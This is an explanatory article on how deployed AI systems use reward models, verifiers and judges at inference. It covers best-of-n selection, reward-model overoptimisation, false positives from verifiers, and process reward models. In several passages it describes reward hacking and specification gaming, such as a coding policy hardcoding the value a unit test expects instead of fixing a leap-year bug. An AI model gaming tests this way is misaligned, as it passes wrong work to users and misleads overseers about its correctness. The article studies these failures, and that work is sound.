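# How often deployed AI systems use reward models, verifiers or judges at inference

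## What it means for a deployed system to use a reward

In machine learning, a reward is a numerical score for what a model has done. Developers use rewards to train large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants and coding tools. The model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer then deploys the model, which means running it on servers for users.

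Whether scoring continues after that point matters to a long dispute in AI safety. Scores used in practice measure what people want imperfectly, so a system that searches hard for high-scoring outputs will tend to find ones that the score overrates. A score used this way therefore has to be very robust. Arguments against this requirement often assume that deployed models run without any explicit reward, and so have no score to search against. That assumption is the *no-reward premise*, and how far it holds depends on how companies run their models.

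### From training to serving

Researchers call the trained model that produces answers or actions the *policy*. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards, comes later. Given a request $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ samples an answer $y$, and a reward function returns a number $r(x,y)$. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family that developers use here, then changes the weights like this:

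$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more likely, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The baseline $b$ is roughly the reward that the policy usually gets. The reward acts only as a multiplier on the update, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below.

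The number can come from a program, such as one that runs tests on code, or from a *reward model*, a network trained to give an output a number that predicts human preference or correctness. To train one on preferences, developers have people choose between pairs of answers, then fit the network so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ equals $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$. Here $r(x,a)$ is the network's number for answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

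Serving a model uses neither the update rule nor the reward $r$. The weights stay fixed, and for each request the server computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer ends. A reward model is a separate network, so an operator who wants to use one at this stage has to run the extra computation and write code that acts on its score. The default is therefore a *single pass*, in which the server returns one sample from the policy with no evaluator acting on it, however long the reasoning before the answer.

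### Where the premise comes from

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, probably did much to popularize the premise. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed the expectation that a capable model trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Training need not produce such an agent. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the trash and the bin, so the update strengthens those computations. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because they weren't driving the behaviour.

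Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward as strongly as for reward itself, so it need not produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that pursue the reward itself. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy gradient methods that are model-free, meaning that the agent acts without first simulating what its actions would lead to. These methods include REINFORCE and its more elaborate successor PPO.

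*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a companion essay of December 2022, extends that argument from what a policy comes to pursue to what happens in deployment. It criticises a plan to write an objective that captures human wishes so well that a very capable agent can safely optimise it, which Turner calls robust grading, and then get the agent to pursue exactly that objective. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have adversarial inputs, meaning things that score high for reasons unrelated to what the grader was meant to measure, because the space of inputs is exponentially large and the agent searching it would be superintelligent. Turner also thinks the plan is unnecessary. A loss function (the quantity that training pushes down, much as it pushes reward up) is a tool for shaping a network and need not resemble the finished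 product. Turner compares it to a chisel: "Use the chisel to make a statue and then toss out the chisel." On this view, what the loss function would output in deployment probably does not matter.

This is the closest Turner comes to the no-reward premise, but it concerns a superintelligent AI that could set its own learning rate to zero, or set the loss itself, so the signal would not influence it. For an ordinary chat assistant, the premise holds only because nobody calculates a reward. Turner also urges developers not to pair an actor that seeks high grades with a grader that must resist deception. Turner's reasoning implies that if they do, the grader will need to be robust but will not be.

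Language models have since cheated on tests often enough that people have asked Turner whether reward was the target after all. In December 2025 Turner answered by separating two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". Specification gaming is finding an unintended route to a high score, such as hardcoding the outputs that a unit test expects. Reward optimisation is pursuing the score for its own sake, whether by overwriting the reward function or by searching at inference time for an input that maximally activates a particular reward model. Turner finds specification gaming common in frontier models but sees no good evidence that they primarily pursue reward. Turner does consider that outcome more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already know what a reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

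An engineer can build that last kind of search around a policy that does not itself seek reward. A short program draws several answers from the policy, scores each one with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring answer. Even if the policy is, as Turner describes, a bundle of habits that do not aim at reward, the system as a whole still optimises the score.

### The reply from search

The distinction that this calls for appeared within hours of Turner's December essay, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture. Direct optimisation works out the best response to each new situation on the spot. Amortised optimisation does the expensive work beforehand, by training a function that maps situations to responses, and afterwards only evaluates that function. For a language model the contrast comes to this:

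$$\text{direct: } y^\star=\arg\max_{y}\, r(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{amortised: } y\sim\pi_{\theta^\star}(\cdot\mid x),\quad \theta^\star=\arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]$$

On the left, $r$ runs on every request, while on the right it runs only in training, and the resulting policy repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward. The post agrees with Turner about amortised systems, but says that for direct optimisers "reward is very much the optimization target", and that with enough computation their behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything they did before. The reward function is the only thing people can control in an unbounded direct optimiser, so safety depends entirely on it. The post also predicts, with considerable stated uncertainty, that advanced systems will be hybrids, mostly amortised with some direct search on top. The Go program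 AlphaGo already worked this way, with a trained network suggesting promising moves and a tree search choosing among them.

*when is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question on the forum LessWrong, cites a stronger claim by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's example is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Its network estimates how good a position is, and its search expands the tree of possible moves. If the search runs long enough, it reaches the ends of games, whose results override any mistakes in the estimates. On this view the network is a cache for the search. Go programs of this type showed this effect when they were ahead by giving away territory to make a win safer, because the search counted wins and ignored margins.

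Turner did not accept the example, because AlphaZero's search uses a learned estimate and not the reward signal itself. But Turner granted that if most of a system's optimisation power came from searching directly on the reward signal, reward would be that system's target. They disagree about AlphaZero but largely agree on the criterion, which is how much of the optimisation happens at run time and what is being optimised. One can apply the same criterion to a chat assistant or a coding agent.

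### Kinds of evaluator

An *evaluator* is anything outside the policy's own generation that scores or judges its output while the system is running. A reward model becomes an evaluator when an operator keeps using it to score outputs after training. A *verifier* checks whether an output is correct. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, or a model trained for the purpose. A *judge* is a general language model prompted to grade, compare or approve outputs. It can be the same model as the policy, called again with different instructions. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, not only the final answer.

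Reward models, verifiers and judges each produce a *proxy score*, a measurement that stands in for the quality people want. How closely the score matches that quality varies widely. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid, but code can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

The plainest way to put a score to work is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ outputs for the same request and return the one that an evaluator scores highest. Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, write it for a reward model as

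$$y^\star = y_{j^\star},\qquad j^\star=\arg\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_j)$$

A softer variant picks answer $j$ at random with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(x,y_j))$. With a small $\beta$ the score has little effect on the choice, and with a very large one the method almost always picks the highest-scoring answer. If the draws are independent and no two scores tie, the highest-scoring of $n$ answers sits on average at the $n/(n+1)$ quantile of the policy's score distribution, which is the 80th percentile for four draws and above the 99th for 256. A higher score need not mean a better answer. On two of the mathematics benchmarks that Geuter and Kornhardt used, accuracy fell at large $n$, which they attributed to probable reward hacking.

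Majority voting, like best-of-n, draws $n$ answers, but it returns the most frequent one. It barely meets the definition of an evaluator, because a tally outside the policy decides what the user gets but does not check whether any answer is good. As $n$ grows, the result converges on the policy's most likely answer, and a flawed score cannot make majority voting choose a rare one.

### One request, four roles

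Suppose a user asks a coding tool to fix a calendar function that crashes on 29 February. In a single pass, the policy reads the file, reasons, and writes a patch, which goes straight to the user. Anything more requires a *harness*, the program around a model that runs its tools, loops and checks.

An evaluator acts as a *gate* when it blocks or passes a single output. For example, a harness might run a project's tests once on a patch, then give the user the patch if the tests pass or an error message if they fail. A filter that withholds dangerous content from a chat answer is also a gate. A gate removes bad outputs without searching for better ones, so its influence is modest unless it rejects nearly everything.

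A system *selects* when it chooses among several outputs. For example, the policy writes eight patches, the harness tests them all, a reward model ranks those that pass, and the user sees only the top one. This is best-of-n with a verifier applied first. From the outside, the exchange may look just like a single pass that took longer or cost more.

In a *loop*, the evaluator sends work back until it passes. The harness runs the tests, returns the failure message to the policy and requests another attempt, perhaps up to some limit on rounds or money. The failure messages give the policy information about the evaluator. The policy can use them to find the real fault in the leap-year logic, or to add a line that returns the expected value for exactly the date in the test. Adding that line is specification gaming at run time, with the weights unchanged. Often the policy decides when to run the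 tests, but they still count as an evaluator because the verdict comes from executing the code and not from the policy's own text.

The last role is to *steer*, or direct a search by scoring unfinished work. Suppose the policy starts several lines of diagnosis, one tracing the bug to the date parser and another to the time-zone library. A process reward model scores each line after every step, and the harness extends the promising ones and drops the others before any patch exists. The score therefore affects what the policy writes as well as which finished answer is chosen. Real systems can combine these roles, for instance by looping over the tests inside each of eight candidates, selecting one and passing it through a gate.

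### What falls outside

A model that writes "let me check that again" partway through its reasoning and then corrects a sum has not called an evaluator. The same weights produce the check as part of the same sample, and nothing outside can overrule it. The distinction is partly a convention, since *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation or planning, and a policy can certainly weigh alternatives in its reasoning. But that reasoning has no separate score that anyone could inspect, harden or switch off. If the harness instead sends the finished answer to the same model in a fresh call with instructions to grade it, that call is a judge.

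Companies also grade outputs after users have received them. An operator might have a judge score a sample of yesterday's conversations to see whether quality has slipped. This is offline evaluation, even though the conversations came from real users. An evaluator is in use at inference only if its score could have changed what the user received for that request. Offline scores may well be used in the next round of training.

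When a person picks between two drafts from an assistant, they use their own judgement instead of an automated score. They can err, but there is no reward function for the policy's outputs to exploit.

Recommendation feeds score posts or videos by predicted clicks or viewing time whenever someone opens the page, and ranking by that score is the product's main function. The premise that deployed systems use no reward was plausible only for generative models, which can produce an answer without ranking anything.

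### Three versions of the premise

"Deployed models run without a reward" can mean any of these:

1. Nothing computes the training reward in deployment.
2. No explicit evaluator of any kind acts on the outputs.
3. Where an evaluator does act, it exerts little optimisation pressure.

The claim that deployed systems do not use their training reward follows most directly from how developers train and serve models, but it matters least to the dispute. A coding tool may run without its preference-trained reward model and still spend an hour revising code against a test suite. The search then optimizes for passing the test suite, so the test suite has to be robust. The claim is also false for any system whose operator reuses the training reward model to choose among drafts.

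Dismissing the robustness problem for deployed systems requires showing either that no evaluator acts on them or that the pressure from evaluators is slight. A single content filter on every request disproves the first claim, so disproving it tells us little. "How often" is also an awkward measure, because a company could gate all of its traffic but select among outputs for only 1% of it, and still use a large share of its computing power on that 1%.

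The claim about pressure is harder to test because pressure comes in degrees. It grows with the number of candidates and rounds, and it also depends on how varied the candidates are and whether the policy sees the verdicts. Choosing the highest-rated of many options tends to favour those that are overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Turner accepts that this does little harm to a researcher who chooses among three projects and misjudges one because of a slightly bad mood. Turner's concern was with agents that search an enormous space of plans for whatever a grader will overrate. A system that uses a test suite to choose among eight patches falls somewhere between these cases.

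## Theory and experiments on choosing outputs by an imperfect score

A short calculation shows how strongly best-of-n, the simplest selection method, optimises for the score. Experiments since 2022 have measured how this optimisation affects quality when the score is only a proxy. The effect depends on how many candidates the system draws and how the evaluator behaves on the few answers it scores highest.

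### How far best-of-n moves the output

Fix a prompt $x$. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample from the policy scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns something that scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. By the same reasoning, it returns something strictly below $y$ with probability $F^-(y)^n$. If no two answers have the same score, subtracting the second probability from the first gives the chance of returning $y$ itself:

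$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and studies how far the new distribution lies from the policy's own. The slope of $u^n$ is at most $n$ between 0 and 1, so best-of-n cannot make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was. If the policy writes an answer once in a billion samples, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a billion, however badly the evaluator overrates it. Turner's worry about searches for whatever a grader overrates applies only weakly to a choice among a few drafts, because each draft is something the policy would write anyway.

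The usual measure of the total shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\bigl(\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)\bigr)$ over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Let $u$ be the percentile of the returned score within the policy's own scores, written as a number from 0 to 1. All $n$ draws fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a single sample has density 1 everywhere. If each individual answer is very unlikely, the divergence is therefore

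$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\bigl(nu^{n-1}\bigr)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

That comes to 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 3.17 nats for $n=64$. It matters whether an evaluator selects outputs or only blocks them, because a gate that blocks few outputs shifts the distribution much less. If a gate passes a fraction $a$ of outputs, the distribution of passed answers differs from the policy's by $-\log a$ nats. A content filter that blocks 1% of answers thus shifts the distribution by 0.01 nats, and a gate would have to reject about 96% of answers to match best-of-64.

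Many papers used $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that the true figure can be far lower when the policy has few possible answers, as with multiple-choice questions. Suppose the policy says yes or no with equal probability and the evaluator favours yes. Best-of-n can at most make yes certain, a shift of $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. If no answer has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is tight when $n^2\delta$ is much smaller than 1. For long answers that each have a probability below one in a million, the error at 64 draws is under 0.01 nats.

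### What a noisy score buys

Divergence measures how far the output moves, not whether it improves. In a favorable case, scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The highest of 16 independent scores averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An answer whose score is $s$ standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 16 raises expected quality by about $1.77\rho$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 0.88 standard deviations. An operator who took the score at face value would expect twice that gain, an overestimate known as the optimizer's curse.

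| Draws | Divergence bound (nats) | Average top score (standard deviations) | Chance that the pick comes from the policy's top 5% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 56% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

Returns diminish quickly here. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 takes more than sixty times as many samples but raises the top score by less than 1.5 standard deviations. More draws still raise expected quality as long as $\rho$ is positive.

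The last column shows why real systems may behave differently. At 64 draws, almost every answer that reaches the user comes from the 5% that the evaluator rates highest. The evaluator's accuracy on the other 95% then hardly matters, but a correlation measured over ordinary samples mostly reflects that 95%.

### The 2022 experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality with human raters would have taken too many labels, so the researchers defined it as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. In the main runs, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to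 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the average gold score, which they set to zero for the unoptimised policy:

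$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both have separate values for each method and proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

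Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats). The curve still fit when they tested it at up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats), which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

Quality declines slowly as draws increase past the peak, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If quality under some proxy peaks at 64 draws, or 3.17 nats, then on the fitted curve it falls back to the level of a single sample when $d$ is twice its value at the peak. Divergence is then four times as large, at 12.7 nats, which takes nearly 900,000 draws to reach. An operator who goes somewhat past the peak mainly wastes computation and gives up part of the gain. Doing worse than a single sample, on average, takes either a very large number of draws or a poor proxy.

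Individual answers follow a less regular pattern than the averages. For the test prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 draws. Among 100 draws, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado sentence at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Among 30,000 draws, the proxy's top answer was a remark about potholes. The gold model also scored this highest of the three, at 0.55, though most people would still say sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy, and the experiment does not measure how far it departs from human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

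Larger proxies did better, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changing smoothly as size increased. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimise more than the smaller one. It gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

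Quality fell even though the normal model rules that out. Gao and colleagues prove an identity under which the gold score always rises with the proxy score when the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy can learn to reward length, and strong selection then picks answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

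In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence, in nats, is therefore a fair measure for comparing best-of-4 with best-of-64, but a poor one for comparing either with a training run.

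Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for a deployed assistant. Its policies had only been through supervised fine-tuning, whereas an operator who reuses the training reward model to choose among drafts is applying it to a policy already optimised against that model, so the easy gains in the proxy score may be gone. Gao and colleagues also did not expect models of that size to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

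### Later fits, and the same pressure in training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their law, performance depends on both the divergence and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The law explains 97 to 99% of the variance, and it holds for both best-of-n and "policy tilting", which reweights the policy's whole distribution in favour of high scores. The effect still appears with a gold model ten times as large and after four years of progress in the models.

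A system can also overoptimise without running any evaluator. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Switching off run-time scoring doesn't undo any damage done in training, but it does stop the system from searching further, on each new request, for answers that the score overrates.

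Selecting outputs at inference can shift a policy's outputs in much the same way as preference training, without changing its weights. The standard objective in preference training is to raise the reward while paying a penalty for divergence from the starting policy. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\lambda r}$, up to normalisation, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change to best-of-n nearly reproduces this solution. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates, and returns the one with the highest score. If scores are uniformly distributed, the divergence exceeds the optimum for the same expected score by at most 0.007 nats.

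### Reward hacking at inference

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as stronger selection continuing to raise the proxy score while true quality falls. They call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold. For best-of-n and several related methods, they prove that expected true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, depending on how true quality varies with the proxy's ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the "inevitability" of reward hacking, the word used in its heading.

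A single turning point is convenient for an operator, who can look for the peak without fearing a second one further out. For best-of-n it satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy score. Solving this requires some measurements of true quality, from a stronger judge for instance, though only once and on a calibration set. The setting then holds for as long as the prompts resemble that set.

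One of their experiments tested the effect of errors among the highest-scoring answers. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that agreed with true quality except among the top scorers, which it ranked in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, plain best-of-n did noticeably worse from about 50 draws upwards, and a softer, randomised variant gave about 10% more true reward. They then trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preference labels from a larger reward model, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators. With some of these proxies, true reward also rose and then fell. Where a proxy disagreed with true quality from the start, the best setting was to ignore it and return an ordinary sample.

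*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With standard best-of-n, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. The remedy applies pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that lowers estimates backed by little evidence. With that correction, accuracy kept improving as samples were added.

### Proofs that plain best-of-n is suboptimal

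How bad can best-of-n get if the reward model is accurate on average? Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error over the policy's own samples, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case the shortfall in true quality is at least a constant times

$$\min\bigl\{1,\ \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}\bigr\}$$

and this grows with $n$. The reason is that an average hides rare mistakes. If an answer has probability $1/n$ under the policy, the reward model can overrate it by $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ and add only $\varepsilon^2$ to its mean squared error. Yet $n$ draws include that answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it if nothing else scores higher. With a typical error of 0.05 and 100 draws, the overrating can be as large as 0.5, half the scale.

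These are worst cases, constructed by putting all the error where it does the most damage. The errors in real reward models may do less damage, but the result shows that good average accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee that heavy selection is safe.

This result does not contradict the theorems Khalaf and colleagues cite, which show that best-of-n is close to optimal in the sense that, for a given divergence, hardly any method wins more comparisons on the proxy score. If that score is wrong for the highest-scoring outputs, raising it efficiently is not an advantage.

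Several groups have looked for methods whose performance does not fall as $n$ grows. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, call a method scaling-monotonic if its shortfall becomes arbitrarily small once the reward model is accurate enough and the number of samples large enough, with no upper limit on that number. Best-of-n fails because, for any fixed error, enough samples will eventually include the overrated answer. Majority voting fails even with a perfect reward model, since several wrong answers may each be more common than the right one. Di and colleagues combine the two methods by discarding every answer that is rare among the samples and applying the reward model only to those that remain. This removes the worst case, in which the reward model overrates a rare answer. They prove that no method can do better in order of magnitude, and in their experiments on mathematics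 problems it performed better than both best-of-n and majority voting.

The filter relies on the same answer appearing more than once, so it works for numerical results but not for essays or long patches, where no two samples are identical.

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, also prove that best-of-n is suboptimal, but in a different sense. They assume the reward is what people want and show that best-of-n uses more samples than necessary. They model a language model as a mixture of several writing styles, one of which is most likely to produce the best answer. Independent draws keep sampling from the whole mixture. Their alternative places high-scoring answers in the prompt before the next draw, so the model gradually concentrates on the more promising style. On several benchmarks it made better use of the same budget. With an imperfect score, this method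 has a drawback that their theory does not cover. Best-of-n can make any answer at most $n$ times more likely, but that limit assumes independent draws from a fixed policy. Once high-scoring attempts influence later ones, the system can move further from its starting distribution with the same number of draws.

### The ceiling set by false positives

Many evaluators accept or reject an output instead of scoring it. In the simplest loop, a system draws samples until one passes, without giving the policy any feedback. The verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer, in which case the system has to sample again, or by accepting a wrong one (a *false positive*), which then goes to the user.

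Suppose 30% of a policy's samples are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, 30 right and 7 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right with probability 30/37, or 81%. More attempts do not raise this figure, since each new sample faces the same odds. In general, if a fraction $p$ of samples are right and the verifier passes a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the ceiling is

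$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If only 5% of samples are right, the same verifier, with its 10% false-positive rate, limits accuracy to 34%. Cutting that rate to 1% raises the ceiling to 84%. A system gets close to its ceiling within a few attempts. When 30% of samples are right, ten attempts already give 80% accuracy, and after that only a better verifier helps.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, and tested it on code. HumanEval is a set of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many hidden tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to judge whether a solution was actually correct. One false positive was a function that was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed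 the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced false positives, meaning incorrect solutions that passed the tests, at higher rates than stronger ones, and the relationship was nearly linear. For some weaker models, even unlimited resampling could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample. Many of the false positives came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed were correct.

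They also counted the harm from accepting wrong code. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The best limit varied between models, and for some it was much higher when errors did little harm.

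Stopping early makes sense because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B as facing 58% easy tasks, on which 87% of samples are correct, and 42% hard tasks, on which 13% are correct. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. With these figures, about one in six solutions that pass on the first attempt is wrong, rising to 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and most solutions that pass on hard tasks are wrong. A harness can therefore record the number of attempts as a useful warning that a solution may be wrong.

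The models and tasks are old and simple by the standards of 2026, so the attempt limits should not carry over to current coding agents. The tests were also written by people. Stroebl and colleagues expect that model-written tests, which are more typical in practice, could widen the gap, but they did not measure this. The formula does not depend on the model or the field. For verifiers with no false positives, such as proof checkers, $f=0$ and the ceiling is 100%.

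### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the samples is right, while selection is the task of picking a right one. If 5% of samples are right, 64 independent draws contain a right answer 96% of the time, but the verifier in the example above picks one only 34% of the time. Results that measure coverage can therefore be far better than the results a user would get.

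Much of the enthusiasm for repeated sampling goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024). According to Stroebl and colleagues, the paper found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, grows predictably with the number of samples over several orders of magnitude. A proof checker can identify the correct samples, so higher coverage means more solved problems. But the paper also found that when reward models ranked the samples, performance stopped improving as the number of samples grew.

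One way to narrow the gap is to combine several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) fits curves to the results of one such method, Weaver, and to coverage and majority voting. If the fitted parameters are listed in the same order as in the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level questions levels off at about 99% for coverage, 84% for Weaver and 72% for majority voting. Weaver would then close a little under half of the gap between majority voting and coverage. These limits are extrapolations, and not all of them are believable. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, the fitted curve for majority voting approaches 100%, and a naive ensemble of verifiers levels off slightly above Weaver. Combining verifiers helps, but a considerable gap remains even on questions with short answers that are easy to compare.

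Accuracy figures in mathematics can also count faulty solutions as correct, because automatic marking usually compares only the final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with manual checks of the solutions. Manual accuracy was lower at every number of samples, so drawing more samples did not remove the faulty solutions. These were more common on harder benchmarks and from general models than from specialised mathematical ones. They matter to students who want to learn from the working, though they may not matter to someone who needs only the final answer.

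In all of this work, the researchers themselves set the system to select among outputs and choose the number of draws. The results can be used to predict what happens to a product that does the same, but they contain almost nothing about how many products do. Beirami and colleagues describe best-of-n as popular, but their example from a major developer is Llama 2, for which Meta used best-of-n outputs for further training. Stroebl and colleagues say they do not claim that resampling is the main way of using computation at inference.

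## Scoring reasoning step by step: experiments and developers' reports

The experiments described so far scored finished answers. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning, so a harness can steer it before the answer is finished. In 2024 this looked like a natural way to turn extra computation into better answers. If the large developers had built their products this way, imperfect scores would now influence much of what users read. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, tried the method in training, abandoned it and published its reasons.

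### From final answers to single steps

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, still trained their verifier on outcomes alone. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, marked a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the mark. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then fell, probably because a larger search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues.

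Two years later, another OpenAI team paid people to mark the steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. Labellers called each step positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Lightman and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to predict the label after every step. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, a solution of $T$ steps scores

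$$R(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

A product favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each score 0.60, while five such steps score 0.77.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at a smaller scale with identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still gave better results. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

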